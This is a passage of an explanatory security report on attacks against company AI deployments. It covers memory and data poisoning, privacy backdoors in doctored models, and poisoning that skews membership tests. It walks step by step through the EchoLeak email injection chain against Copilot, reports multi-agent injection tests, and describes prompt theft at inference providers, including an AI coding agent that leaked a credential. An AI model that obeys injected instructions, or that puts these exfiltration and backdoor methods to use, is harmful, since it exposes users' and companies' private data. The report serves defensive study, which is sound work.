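Dash and colleagues therefore want agents to check content as they save it, using rules about what they may store and from whom. This is sensible but not sufficient. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that existing defences of this kind are much less effective against any attack subtler than direct corruption of the memory. According to Yang and colleagues' description of that work, some records pass the filter because they become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together, or after a later trigger.

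### What depends on the name

Researchers do not agree on what to call these attacks. Vassilev and colleagues classify knowledge base poisoning as a form of indirect prompt injection, one way to make a system produce false output. Their index has no entry for memory poisoning. Qian uses "data poisoning" for the planting of documents. Lu and colleagues reserve that term for attacks on training data and treat "knowledge poisoning" as separate from both data poisoning and prompt injection.

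The NIST classification makes sense for describing the access an attacker needs, since planting a command and planting a false bank notice both require resource control. It is less helpful for choosing a defence, because a filter that looks for commands will miss the bank notice.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that naming threats by type hides which component needs fixing. Chu instead sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and by whether they act within a single response, within a session, or across sessions, or lie dormant in the model, as a backdoor does.

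If Ostrey files the forged bank notice under "data poisoning", the report may go to the vendor that trained the model, which can't remove anything from Ostrey's document store. If Ostrey files it under "prompt injection", the security team may buy a detector that finds nothing wrong with the notice. The people who can fix the problem are those who decide what goes into the store, though they may not control all of it. Zhurekbay and colleagues point out that a company running a RAG system chooses the model, the search software and the system prompt, but outside editors, suppliers and staff may write the documents.

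The name also matters because the two attacks need different repairs. After data poisoning, deleting the bad examples doesn't change the trained model, so someone has to retrain or repair it. If the knowledge base was poisoned, deleting the document and its chunks from the search index should be enough to correct future answers, because the model never learned the false claim. Ostrey would still have to find out who had already paid the wrong account.

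Memory is harder to clean, because an agent that acts on a planted note may record what it did, creating a new note with the same content. Yang and colleagues traced this spread in all five memory systems. Among later sessions that retrieved any of the tailored text, between 37% and 63% retrieved at least one entry that the text had spread to after the original save. They did not test deletion, but these figures suggest that removing only the original entry would often leave the attack working. A company would have to search for every later entry that repeats the claim, or restore the memory from a copy made before the attack.

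Deletion is no longer enough once the company has fine-tuned a model on the affected documents or conversations. The false claim may then also be in the model's parameters, and the attack counts as data poisoning.

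## Can one attack make another stronger?

An attacker who can poison a model can make it leak far more of its training data. In one experiment, tampering with a model before a customer fine-tuned it let an attacker identify 87% of the customer's records, up from 5%. Poisoning can also make membership tests give wrong answers, and a prompt injection sent by email can trigger a backdoor. Most of these combinations require access before or during training and again when the model is in use, so they are harder to carry out than either attack alone.

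### Mislabelled copies

An attacker who wants to know whether a record is in a training set gains nothing by adding more copies of it, because the model would then memorise the record whether or not the original was in the set. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (*Truth Serum*, 2022) instead added copies with a wrong label, so that the model's answer depends heavily on whether the genuine record is also present.

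A simple example is a classifier that labels a picture by a majority vote of the three most similar pictures in its training data. To find out whether a particular picture of a ship is in that data, the attacker adds one exact copy labelled "ship", another labelled "frog" and a slightly altered copy labelled "frog". If the original is there, the three closest matches are the original and its two exact copies, and "ship" wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the altered copy becomes the third match and "frog" wins. The attacker can be certain of the answer after a single query.

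Mislabelled copies affect neural networks much as they affect a vote. Without poisoning, the networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained were at least 99.98% confident that one picture showed a ship, whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies in the training data, their confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had also trained on the genuine picture and at most 2.4% if they had not. Any confidence above 2.4% therefore showed that a network had trained on the genuine picture.

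The team chose 250 pictures at random from a standard image collection, added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each, and ran LiRA with 128 shadow models. Eight copies of a picture, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the share of members found from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The pictures that had been safest lost the most protection. Among the 5% hardest to attack, four copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. Being ordinary therefore does little to protect a record that an attacker targets. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, but the team was attacking all 250 pictures at once.

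This attacker has to know the target record. *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that do not need this because they target a whole category, such as every aeroplane in the training data. For one network, adding mislabelled pictures raised the AUC of membership inference from 0.60 to 0.93. Adding correctly labelled pictures with barely visible alterations raised it to 0.86. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the attack with mislabelled pictures found only about 7% of members, and the one with altered pictures about 2%. The altered pictures also had almost no effect when the developer fine-tuned the whole network instead of only its last layers.

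Language models learn from text without labels, so Tramèr and colleagues adapted their method. They hid a random six-digit number in about 3 million tokens of Wikipedia text and added 64 copies of the words that came before the number, each followed by a run of zeros. The zeros serve as the wrong label. Training on them makes every other continuation very unlikely, so even a slightly higher probability for the true number stands out. This cut the number of guesses an attacker needed by a factor of about 3.5. When the attacker could also choose the words before the secret, the median fell from 9,018 guesses to 230.

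The models were small versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. But the method needs only a few dozen short texts. A customer of Ostrey could file tickets that repeat the opening of a neighbour's complaint, followed by a false telephone number. To benefit from this, they would also need to see the probability the model assigns to each possible number, which customers cannot do.

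### Doctored models that leak a customer's records

Most later work on language models does not assume that the attacker can write to the private data. Instead, the attacker publishes a doctored model and waits for somebody to fine-tune it. Companies often fine-tune on their own computers to keep their records in-house, but this does not help if the model's answers to questions from the public reveal those records.

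Two teams independently published attacks of this kind in 2024, both under the title *Privacy Backdoors*. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) aimed to improve membership inference. Their attacker collects the records of interest and trains the model heavily on them before releasing it. When a customer fine-tunes the model, its memory of each record is reinforced if the record is in the customer's data and fades if it isn't. This makes the difference in loss between members and non-members much larger than usual.

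They tested this on GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters, using personal records that each appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the share of members found rose from 4.9% to 87.4%, while the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. In the earlier example of a clinic with 1,000 patients among 100,000 residents, a flagged resident's chance of being a patient would rise from about 5% to 47%. When the customer used LoRA, the share found rose from 2.0% to 32.6%.

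Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Forget to Flourish*, got better results by making the model unlearn. Training on slightly altered copies of a text usually discourages a model from memorising the exact wording, so the team reasoned that training a model against altered copies would encourage memorisation. Their attacker knows the first fifth of each text and wants to recover the rest. The attacker uses the clean model to generate an ending for each opening, then trains the model to assign those endings lower probability. The attacker also limits how much this training worsens the model's performance on ordinary text, so that the model stays usable.

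After full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, this attacker recovered 177 of 500 news texts, compared with 93 from an untampered model. For records containing personal information, the number rose from 8 to 32 out of 500. With LoRA, the attacker recovered only 18 news texts, compared with 6 from the untampered model, and 5 personal records, compared with none.

Rashid and colleagues also tried Wen and colleagues' method on the 7-billion-parameter model and found almost no benefit. With poisoning, the attack identified 9.6% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 8.2% without it. They were testing a rival method, but the conditions also differed, since Wen and colleagues had used a far smaller model and repeated each record ten times. The 87% figure is therefore a poor guide to results with a larger model and records that appear once.

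Feng and Tramèr (2024), the other team, built "data traps" that store whole training examples in the model's parameters. A trap is a unit in the network with the output

h = max(0, w·x + b)

where x is the list of numbers that represents a training example. The attacker sets w and b so that very few examples make the output positive. When one does, a step of training changes the parameters by

Δw = −ηgx and Δb = −ηg

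where η is the step size and g measures how strongly the model's error depends on h. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x, the example itself. The attacker knows the original parameters, so they can calculate both changes from the fine-tuned model.

Thousands of later training steps could overwrite the captured example. Feng and Tramèr prevent this by making g large and positive, so that the first capture pushes the unit's output to zero for every later example. Further training then no longer changes the unit. They reconstructed dozens of examples from image and text classifiers. For transformers, the type of network behind current language models, the attacker has to read the fine-tuned parameters. This is possible if the customer publishes the model, but not if the customer only offers a chat window.

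More recent attacks work through a chat window. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a special instruction by reproducing a user's message from their training data that starts with a given word. After a customer fine-tunes such a model on new messages, it still responds to the instruction, but now reproduces the customer's messages.

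Zhang and colleagues tested models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. The attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the users' messages word for word, or up to 94.9% if the attacker already knew every first word used in the messages. The doctored models did as well as clean ones on general benchmarks. A suspicious customer could test for the attack by asking the model to repeat its training data, but the attacker can guard against this test by using a nonsense phrase as the instruction. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the nonsense phrase recovered 35.9% of messages, while a plain request recovered 6.2%, close to the 4.6% from a clean model.

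The attack works when fine-tuning teaches the model to predict users' messages as well as the replies, which is the default in several popular tools. At Ostrey, those messages are the customers' complaints, including any personal details. The attack also takes many queries. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 answers for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words.

Random strings such as passwords are harder to steal this way. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Zhang and colleagues' method recovered none of them, while their own method recovered more than 98% of the artificial secrets they planted. They tampered with the code that comes with some models. During fine-tuning, the code looks for text that resembles a secret, gives each secret an identifier, and trains the model to return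 the secret when given that identifier. The attacker later prompts the model with the identifiers one by one. Each answer includes a check code that shows whether the secret is real or the model made it up.

This is closer to ordinary malicious software than to model poisoning, but it works even if the training computer has no internet connection. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, required users to run such code. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) covers privacy backdoors in federated fine-tuning.

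### Making a membership test give the wrong answer

Authors and auditors also use membership inference to find out whether a developer trained on particular data. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Really is a Member?* that poisoning can make these tests mislead the people who rely on them.

The attack depends on the difference between texts that count as copies and texts that affect the model as a copy would. Under one common definition, a text is a member if it shares a run of seven tokens with something in the training data. To cause a false positive, the attacker writes passages that share no such run with the target text but have nearly the same effect on the model's internal activity. To cause a false negative, the attacker replaces a copy of the target with a passage that shares a run of seven tokens with it but little else.

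Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 personal records. Without poisoning, the best membership test had an AUC of 0.647. With one poisoned passage for each member and ten for each non-member, its AUC fell to 0.089, so it wrongly scored non-members above members about 91% of the time.

Pooling the results for many records did not help. Dataset inference pools them to judge whether a developer used a whole dataset, and reports a p-value that should be low if the developer did. Poisoning raised the p-value for members from 0.007 to 0.999 and lowered it for non-members from 0.952 to below 0.001.

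The team also proved that a test's accuracy on clean data limits its resistance to poisoning. They define a test's advantage as the average score it gives a text when the text is a member minus the average when it is not. The theorem states that

A(clean) + A(poisoned) ≤ δ

where δ measures how far the attacker's passages fall short of imitating the effect of the texts they stand in for. Suppose a test gives members an average score of 0.8 and non-members 0.3, an advantage of 0.5. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero and poisoning swaps the two averages, so the advantage becomes −0.5. If each imitation misses by 0.1, poisoned non-members score 0.7 and poisoned members 0.4. The advantage is then −0.3, and the sum is 0.2, which equals δ. A more accurate test gives the attacker a bigger gap to exploit, unless its design also makes the imitation harder.

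In a data dispute, a test's error rate on clean data is not enough to show that the test is reliable. Mangaokar and colleagues give the example of a disgruntled author who plants passages online so that an honest developer's model appears to have trained on a novel. A court would need to know whether anyone with an interest in the outcome could have written some of the training data, which is usually possible when a model is trained on the open web. Searching the training data would give much better evidence, because it would show that the novel was absent.

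False negatives are harder for an outsider to cause, because they require replacing genuine copies, not just adding text. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, with the poison already in the dataset, so they do not show how often passages planted on the web would mislead a test of a large pretrained model. These tests perform poorly on such models even without poisoning.

### Backdoors and injected text

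Indirect injection can deliver a backdoor's trigger. An email or web page could carry the rare string from Hu and colleagues' agent experiments. The planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction, because the model learned the harmful action in training. A detector that looks for commands would probably miss it, and a model that reliably ignores commands in emails might still respond to the trigger.

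Poisoning might also make a model more likely to follow injected instructions in general. Models learn from examples to ignore commands in fetched text, so examples of the opposite could weaken that training. This could happen by accident at Ostrey. If customers often write "please copy your reply to my installer" and staff do so, fine-tuning on those tickets could teach the assistant to carry out requests in incoming messages. Sanderson and colleagues' 90 altered examples are only a rough guide to how many tickets this would take, because obeying an email is a different behaviour from dropping refusals.

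### What access each combination requires

| Combination | Access before or during training | Access afterwards | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled copies, then membership inference | Training data control | Query access with confidence scores | The target record |
| Doctored model, then membership inference | Model control, and a victim who adopts the model | Query access with token probabilities | The candidate records |
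| Doctored model, then extraction by chat | The same | Query access | Openings of the texts, or common first words |
| Doctored model, then extraction from its parameters | The same | The fine-tuned parameters | Roughly what the data looks like |
| Poisoning to mislead someone else's membership test | Training data control | None | The text that the other person will test |
| Backdoor, then a trigger sent by email | Training data control or model control | Resource control | The trigger |
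| Extraction, then membership inference to check the results | None | Query access, ideally with token probabilities | Nothing about particular records |

Adding mislabelled copies is most realistic when organisations pool their data, because each partner can write to the training set and query the trained model. Tramèr and colleagues simulated a partner who supplied half the data and mislabelled it all. Without poisoning, an attacker would have to accept a false positive rate of 24% to find half of the other partner's records. The poisoning cut this rate to 3%.

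Doctored models are a more realistic threat to a company that downloads a model and fine-tunes it on private records. The attacker gets the first kind of access by giving the model away and the second when the company opens its product to the public, so neither step involves a break-in. The attacker's main difficulty is getting companies to choose the doctored model over better-known ones.

Ostrey's assistant is less exposed because only staff can chat with it. An intruder who tampered with the model at the vendor would still need a staff login or another way to ask it questions. The intruder might be able to use the support inbox, by emailing the instruction that makes the model reproduce a ticket. The assistant could then send the ticket back in its reply. But the attack needs 2,000 answers for each opening word, so the intruder would have to send so many emails that somebody would probably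 notice.

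## Why does company use of AI widen the attack surface?

A company widens its attack surface when it connects a model to its own systems. More outsiders can then write text that the model reads, and the model can reach whatever those systems hold. The model's output can also trigger actions, and more suppliers handle the data. If one system combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, an outsider can steal data with injected text. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could do this with a single email to a user of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that thousands of companies use.

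### From choosing a model to connecting tools

Someone who types a question into a basic public chatbot exposes very little, because the text is mostly their own, the chatbot cannot open their files, and only they receive the answer. Vassilev and colleagues include two diagrams of how a company adopts a language model, one of the pipeline and one of a reference architecture. For a company like Ostrey, the pump maker, adoption involves four steps, each of which permits new attacks.

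| Step | What the company adds | Attacks it newly permits |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Parameters that someone else trained, often on someone else's servers | Model poisoning, backdoors from the developer's training data, theft of requests at the supplier |
| Adapting it | Private records in the fine-tuning data | Data poisoning by anyone who writes those records; membership inference and extraction |
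| Connecting data | Documents and email in the model's context | Indirect prompt injection, knowledge base poisoning, leaks from one user's files to another user |
| Connecting tools | The ability to act | Exfiltration and other unauthorised actions, and memory poisoning if the agent can save notes |

A company can skip some steps, such as fine-tuning. If Ostrey had never fine-tuned a model on its tickets, nobody could extract them from the parameters. But if it used RAG to search the tickets instead, the risk would only move to the context, which would then contain their text.

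The NIST taxonomy's index shows how much of the risk comes from what a model is connected to. For predictive AI, it lists four kinds of privacy compromise, all aimed at the model or its training data. For generative AI, it lists nine, including "compromising connected resources" and "leaking information from user interactions", neither of which depends on what the model learned in training.

### What changes when a model reads the inbox

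Once Ostrey's AI assistant reads the company inbox, any email from a stranger can act as an instruction. Before Ostrey had the assistant, those emails went to a person, who would not search the shared documents for a contract just because a customer asked them to in a complaint. A supplier's quotation in the shared documents can also act as an instruction, and so can a web page if the assistant can browse. Ostrey can't list everyone who can write to its model, because it doesn't know who will email it in the future.

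The assistant also has the combined permissions of the systems Ostrey connects to it. An outsider who wanted a supplier contract and a customer's telephone number once had to get into the document store and the support inbox separately, but one successful injection may now reach both. Many employees have as much access, but a stranger can't control them with a line of white text. The assistant is good at searching, so a salary file that somebody shared too widely years ago becomes easy to find.

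Because the assistant can send email, a bad answer can have effects outside the chat window. Even when a model has no such tool, other software can act on its output. For example, an email program may load the images in an answer, and a company's servers may automatically run code that a coding agent has saved.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

An outsider can steal data through indirect injection only if the system can access private data, reads text that the outsider can influence, and can send information where the outsider can see it. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025.

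Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. If the assistant read only documents written by Ostrey's own staff, an outsider couldn't instruct it. If it could read outside email and open contracts but send nothing out, an injection could still mislead an employee but couldn't deliver the contract. Removing the private data is hard, because even an assistant that reads only the support inbox could leak other customers' complaints.

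The three do not all have to be present at the same time. An agent with memory might save an attacker's instruction on Monday and open the contract on Thursday, in a session that contains no outside email.

A rough count shows why each new connection matters. Let w be the number of sources that outsiders can write to, d the number of private stores and e the number of ways out. If the model can use all of them together, the number of possible routes for theft is

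routes = w × d × e

Suppose outsiders can write to Ostrey's support inbox and to supplier documents in the shared store. The assistant can read three kinds of private material (contracts, salary files and customers' details) and can send data out through email and images in its answers. An attack route combines one entry point, one kind of private material and one way out, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes. Adding a web browser lets the assistant read pages that outsiders wrote and send data in the addresses it visits. That one tool more than doubles the number of routes, to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. The count doesn't measure how likely each route is to work, and one easy route is worse than 20 that almost always fail. But if Ostrey closes every way out, no routes remain.

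Only theft by indirect injection requires the model to have a way to send data out. A forged bank notice in the document store can work without one because an employee makes the payment. A user who attacks the model directly can read the stolen text on the screen. An intruder at the company that runs the model can copy requests as they arrive.

### EchoLeak, from email to leaked data

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that met all three parts of the condition. Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook and Teams, and can read any email or file that the employee using it can open. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. Aim Security, a security company, found the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in January 2025. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10.

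The attacker has no account at the victim's company and cannot prompt Copilot directly. They send an employee an ordinary-looking email with no malicious attachment, so the spam filter lets it through. The email contains instructions for Copilot, worded as a business request to the recipient. Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions, which would have caught a crude command to ignore previous instructions but missed this polite version. The system failed to separate text that Copilot should only read from instructions it should follow.

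Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about their work. Copilot searches for relevant material, finds the email and puts it in its context beside internal documents. This is the second boundary to fail, because nothing separates a stranger's message from the company's own files. Copilot then follows the email's instructions, which tell it to collect the most sensitive details in its context and leave the email out of its answer.

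Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attacker needed another way to get the data out. The instructions told Copilot to include a link to the attacker's server, with the stolen details written into the web address. Microsoft had anticipated this and used a filter to remove external links from Copilot's answers. But Markdown, the simple formatting language that Copilot uses, has two ways of writing a link, and the filter recognised only one.

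At this stage the employee would still have had to click the link. Aim Security's researchers avoided this by having Copilot present the address as an image, which the program showing the answer tries to load automatically. That program could load images only from a list of approved domains. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages was. Copilot's image therefore pointed to the Teams service, which requested the attacker's address, and that address contained the stolen details. This last protection failed because the list included a service that would forward requests to any server.

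The attacker could then read the data in their server's log, while the employee saw an answer with what looked like a broken image.

Each protection blocked the attack it was designed for, but Aim Security found variants that got past them all and fitted the whole attack in one email. Fixing any single gap would have stopped that version, but the system would still have combined access to private files, email from outside the company and a way to send data out.

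Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack, which is accurate in that the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, but they do have to ask Copilot a question that brings the email into its context. The attacker gets only what Copilot can read for that employee, so an email to a finance director is likely to be worth more than one to a trainee.

Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after Aim Security reported the flaw, and customers did not have to do anything. The company found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. EchoLeak shows that theft by email was possible in a widely used product with several layers of protection, but not how often attackers try it or succeed.

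### When agents pass work to each other

Some companies divide work among several agents. One may search documents, another may run code, and an agent called the orchestrator assigns the tasks. Each agent's output becomes another agent's input, so an attacker who misleads one may affect the others.

Paul and Nandy tested this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), using a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. They listed 14 attack routes and tried 50 malicious texts on each. They counted an attempt as successful if the targeted agent acted outside its permitted role. The system's only protection was its system prompts, which told the agents to reject unauthorised requests.

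| Where the instruction enters | Routes tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's request to the orchestrator | 3 | 19% |
| Documents and other tool outputs | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
| Manipulation of the orchestrator's decisions | 3 | 28% |

An instruction in a retrieved document was the most effective single route, at 48%. Direct requests were least effective, which fits OpenAI's finding that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted direct injections better than indirect ones.

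Protecting one route did little to protect the others. When Paul and Nandy made each agent sign its messages cryptographically, injection through those messages fell from 31% to 2.8%. Injection through tool outputs stayed at 43%, because a signature proves which agent sent a message, not whether a document had already misled that agent. With this and three other protections in place, they report an overall attack success rate of 4.2%, although their figures for the separate categories average 3.2%.

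The 43% is a poor estimate of the risk to a company today. Paul and Nandy used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and newer models resist injection much better. They also revised texts that failed in early rounds to make them work better against the agents' instructions. For each route, they reported only the highest of the three models' success rates, which exaggerates the typical result. If all three models had a true rate of 40% and each were tested in 50 independent attempts, the highest measured rate would average about 46% by chance alone.

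Paul and Nandy's main text does not explain how they confirmed that an agent had acted. An agent's reply is not enough to confirm this. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated security tests for agents, warns that a reply that appears to comply doesn't prove that the harmful action took place. An action can also leave no sign in the reply.

The two researchers also tested only one system, with no single-agent version for comparison, so their study cannot show that dividing the same work among six agents made the company less safe. It does show that messages between agents are a separate route for attacks, which a filter on incoming documents and requests would not check.

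*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious instruction becomes harder to recognise as agents pass it along. A group of agents is shopping for a user when a website returns an error. One agent looks for a solution and finds a forum post by the attacker, with a made-up fix that involves uploading the user's session information. Each agent summarises the fix for the next one. By the time it reaches the agent that does the uploading, it looks like a routine technical task, with no mention of the forum post. A person who approves only the final step could easily mistake it for routine too.

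### Suppliers that see every prompt

A company that doesn't run its own model sends each prompt to an inference provider, a business that runs models for others. The prompt includes everything the application put in the context, so when Ostrey's assistant opens a supplier contract, the provider receives the contract too. Some companies also use a router, a service that forwards each request to one of many providers. Every business that handles the request can see the full prompt and response.

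*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dragos to find out who reads these prompts. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained unique web links and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, decoys that security engineers call canary tokens. Dragos put each secret in only one place, so any use of it showed which prompt a person or program had read.

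*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that intruders had broken into at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) adds that the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before a model processed them. The intruder was therefore probably copying traffic as it arrived. Within hours, they were testing some of the keys planted in the requests and using them to look for files and more passwords. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the intruders almost certainly copied those as well.

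Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace where individuals resell access to models, sellers offered the lowest prices and recorded the prompts they received. One seller in France copied passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' servers. One of the stolen keys had reached the marketplace through a router that secretly forwarded some of its customers' traffic there, so a company that never used the marketplace could still have had its prompts read by a seller.

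Suppliers can also change a company's prompts. Dragos found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The accounts do not describe this as an attack, but anyone in the seller's position could insert instructions without emailing the company or planting a document.

Many of the affected requests carried a Zero Data Retention setting, which is meant to keep a provider from routinely storing a prompt after answering it. The setting did not stop intruders from copying requests as they came in because, as Moore noted, a privacy setting doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

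Not every company followed the setting. The systems of one Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened when Dragos used the laboratory's models through American hosting companies, so choosing an American host did not keep the prompts from reaching the laboratory.

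An opened link is weaker evidence of misuse than a stolen key, because automated security software often checks links. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that after the router company OpenRouter announced the problems, the Chinese developer MiniMax said its security monitoring had collected links from forwarded requests and visited some of them. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties, and has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has identified. But automatic checks do not explain everything Dragos observed. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

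OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company is adapting Dragos's method to run its own checks.

The experiment does not give a breach rate for the industry, because Dragos chose which services to test. It may also have missed thefts, since an intruder who copied a key and never tried it would have left no sign. Dragos sells security products and has an interest in such findings, but several providers have confirmed incidents of their own:

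- Together AI's *Security event* (2026) is a notice to customers about leaked prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that one of the company's AI coding agents had put a credential in public code. An intruder used it to download samples of customers' prompts that the company had kept from testing, including five of the planted decoys.
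- NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in through a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched requests on one server as the model processed them, including those in a confidential mode.
- Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a breach at the provider Fireworks AI exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a popular app for notes and documents. A Notion customer could have been affected without ever having dealt with Fireworks.

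Several companies may also depend on the same supplier without knowing it. Ofonagoro writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) that separate incidents at three leading developers reportedly involved one firm.

### Is this just ordinary software risk?

A sceptic could reply that companies have connected their systems and shared data with suppliers for decades. Leaked credentials and flaws in server software are familiar problems, and neither the Together AI nor the NEAR AI break-in depended on fooling a model. Companies also have access controls, logs and contracts, which people using chatbots at home mostly lack.

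This is largely right about suppliers, and partly right about the rest.

| Cause of the widening | What ordinary controls can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| More people can write to what the model reads | Limit who can add documents | Customers and suppliers still have to be able to send email |
| The model has combined permissions | Restrict it to what the current user may open | An injection can use everything that user may open |
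| Output triggers actions | Block unknown destinations and record what the model sends | Approved services may pass data on, and a log may reveal a theft only afterwards |
| More suppliers handle the data | Let the company choose suppliers, set terms and claim damages | Terms do not bind companies that never signed them, or stop an intruder |

Access controls, the strongest part of the sceptic's case, limit what an agent can do but don't prevent prompt injection. In Paul and Nandy's test, giving each agent only the tools its role required stopped every observed attempt to use another role's tools. Injection through tool outputs still succeeded 34% of the time, because an agent can do harm with the tools it is supposed to have. EchoLeak did not break Microsoft's access controls, because Copilot opened files that the employee was allowed to read, though the instructions came from someone without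 that permission.

Logs help a company find out what happened and whom to warn, but they are less useful for spotting an injection as it happens, because the model's actions can look like normal work. In the EchoLeak attack, the employee's own program requested an image from an approved Microsoft service. To trace the leak, an investigator would need to know which documents and emails were in Copilot's context when it wrote the answer, and ordinary access logs may not record that.

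A company has an advantage over a consumer because its contracts can specify a particular provider, require notice of any breach and forbid a supplier to pass its data on. But the customers in Dragos's experiment whose traffic went to the marketplace did not know it was involved, so they could not have negotiated terms with it. A commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank, argues that customers may lack both the bargaining power and the technical visibility to check companies further up the chain. In *Same same but also different* (2025), Google's security adviser Anton Chuvakin similarly describes AI supply chains as more complex and opaque than those of traditional software. Google may benefit from this claim because it sells cloud services that compete with smaller providers, but Dragos's discovery of several hundred unidentified systems along about 2,000 routes supports it.

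Companies may also have these controls available without using them. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* cites a 2025 IBM report in which 13% of organisations had suffered AI-related breaches, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Without the same figure for organisations that had no breach, this does not show that the missing controls caused the breaches, but it suggests that a company cannot assume its existing controls cover its AI systems.

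## Which defences help against which attacks?

Most defences work against one or two of these attacks and do little about the others. For example, filtering the training data won't stop commands injected through an email, and a detector for injected commands won't keep a model from outputting a customer's telephone number. Restricting what the model can access and do gives the broadest protection, because it limits the harm from both backdoors and injections, but it usually makes the system less useful.

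| Defence | Data and model poisoning | Membership inference and extraction | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Knowledge base and memory poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where data came from | Partial; helps with repair | Helps find records to delete | None | Partial, if the system restricts outside text | Partial; helps with repair |
| Checking files against published hashes | Catches changes made after publication | None | None | None | None |
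| Filtering training data | Partial | Strong for whatever it removes | None | None | None |
| Testing the model before use | Catches general damage, rarely a backdoor | Measures the leak | Measures resistance | Measures resistance | Little |
| Differential privacy | Only against a few records | Strong if ε is small | None | None | None |
| Limiting outputs and queries | None | Partial | Partial | Little | None |
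| Training the model to rank instructions | None | None | Partial | Partial | Planted commands only |
| Injection detectors | None | None | Partial | Partial | Mostly planted commands |
| Restricting access and actions | Limits the harm | None | Limits the harm | Strong, at a cost | Limits harmful actions, not false answers |

### Checking data and models

Recording the source of each training example lets a company limit how much any one person contributes. Suppose Ostrey, the pump maker, stored the customer's account with each support ticket and used at most 20 tickets per account for fine-tuning. Someone who wanted to plant 90 altered examples, the number that worked in the experiment on refusals, would need at least five accounts. For use after an attack, Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the examples that caused it. The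 company can then use its records to find and remove everything else from the same source.

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file in any way almost certainly changes the code. If the publisher of a training set lists a hash for each file, a developer can compute the hashes after downloading and reject any file that doesn't match. This catches pages replaced by an attacker who bought a lapsed domain, but not pages that were already poisoned when the publisher computed the hashes. Similarly, a doctored model will match the hash its own publisher provides.

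Filters can remove some poison by flagging examples that differ from the rest. They work best when the attacker controls a large share of the data. The web filters in the comment-section study rejected most pages without detecting the poison. One early method removed any example that lowered the model's accuracy, but a backdoor example would probably pass that check because it has little effect on how the model handles ordinary inputs.

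Ordinary performance tests miss backdoors because the tests do not include the trigger, and a tester has little chance of finding it by guessing. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities. A tester who tried a million every second would cover about 3% of them in a year.

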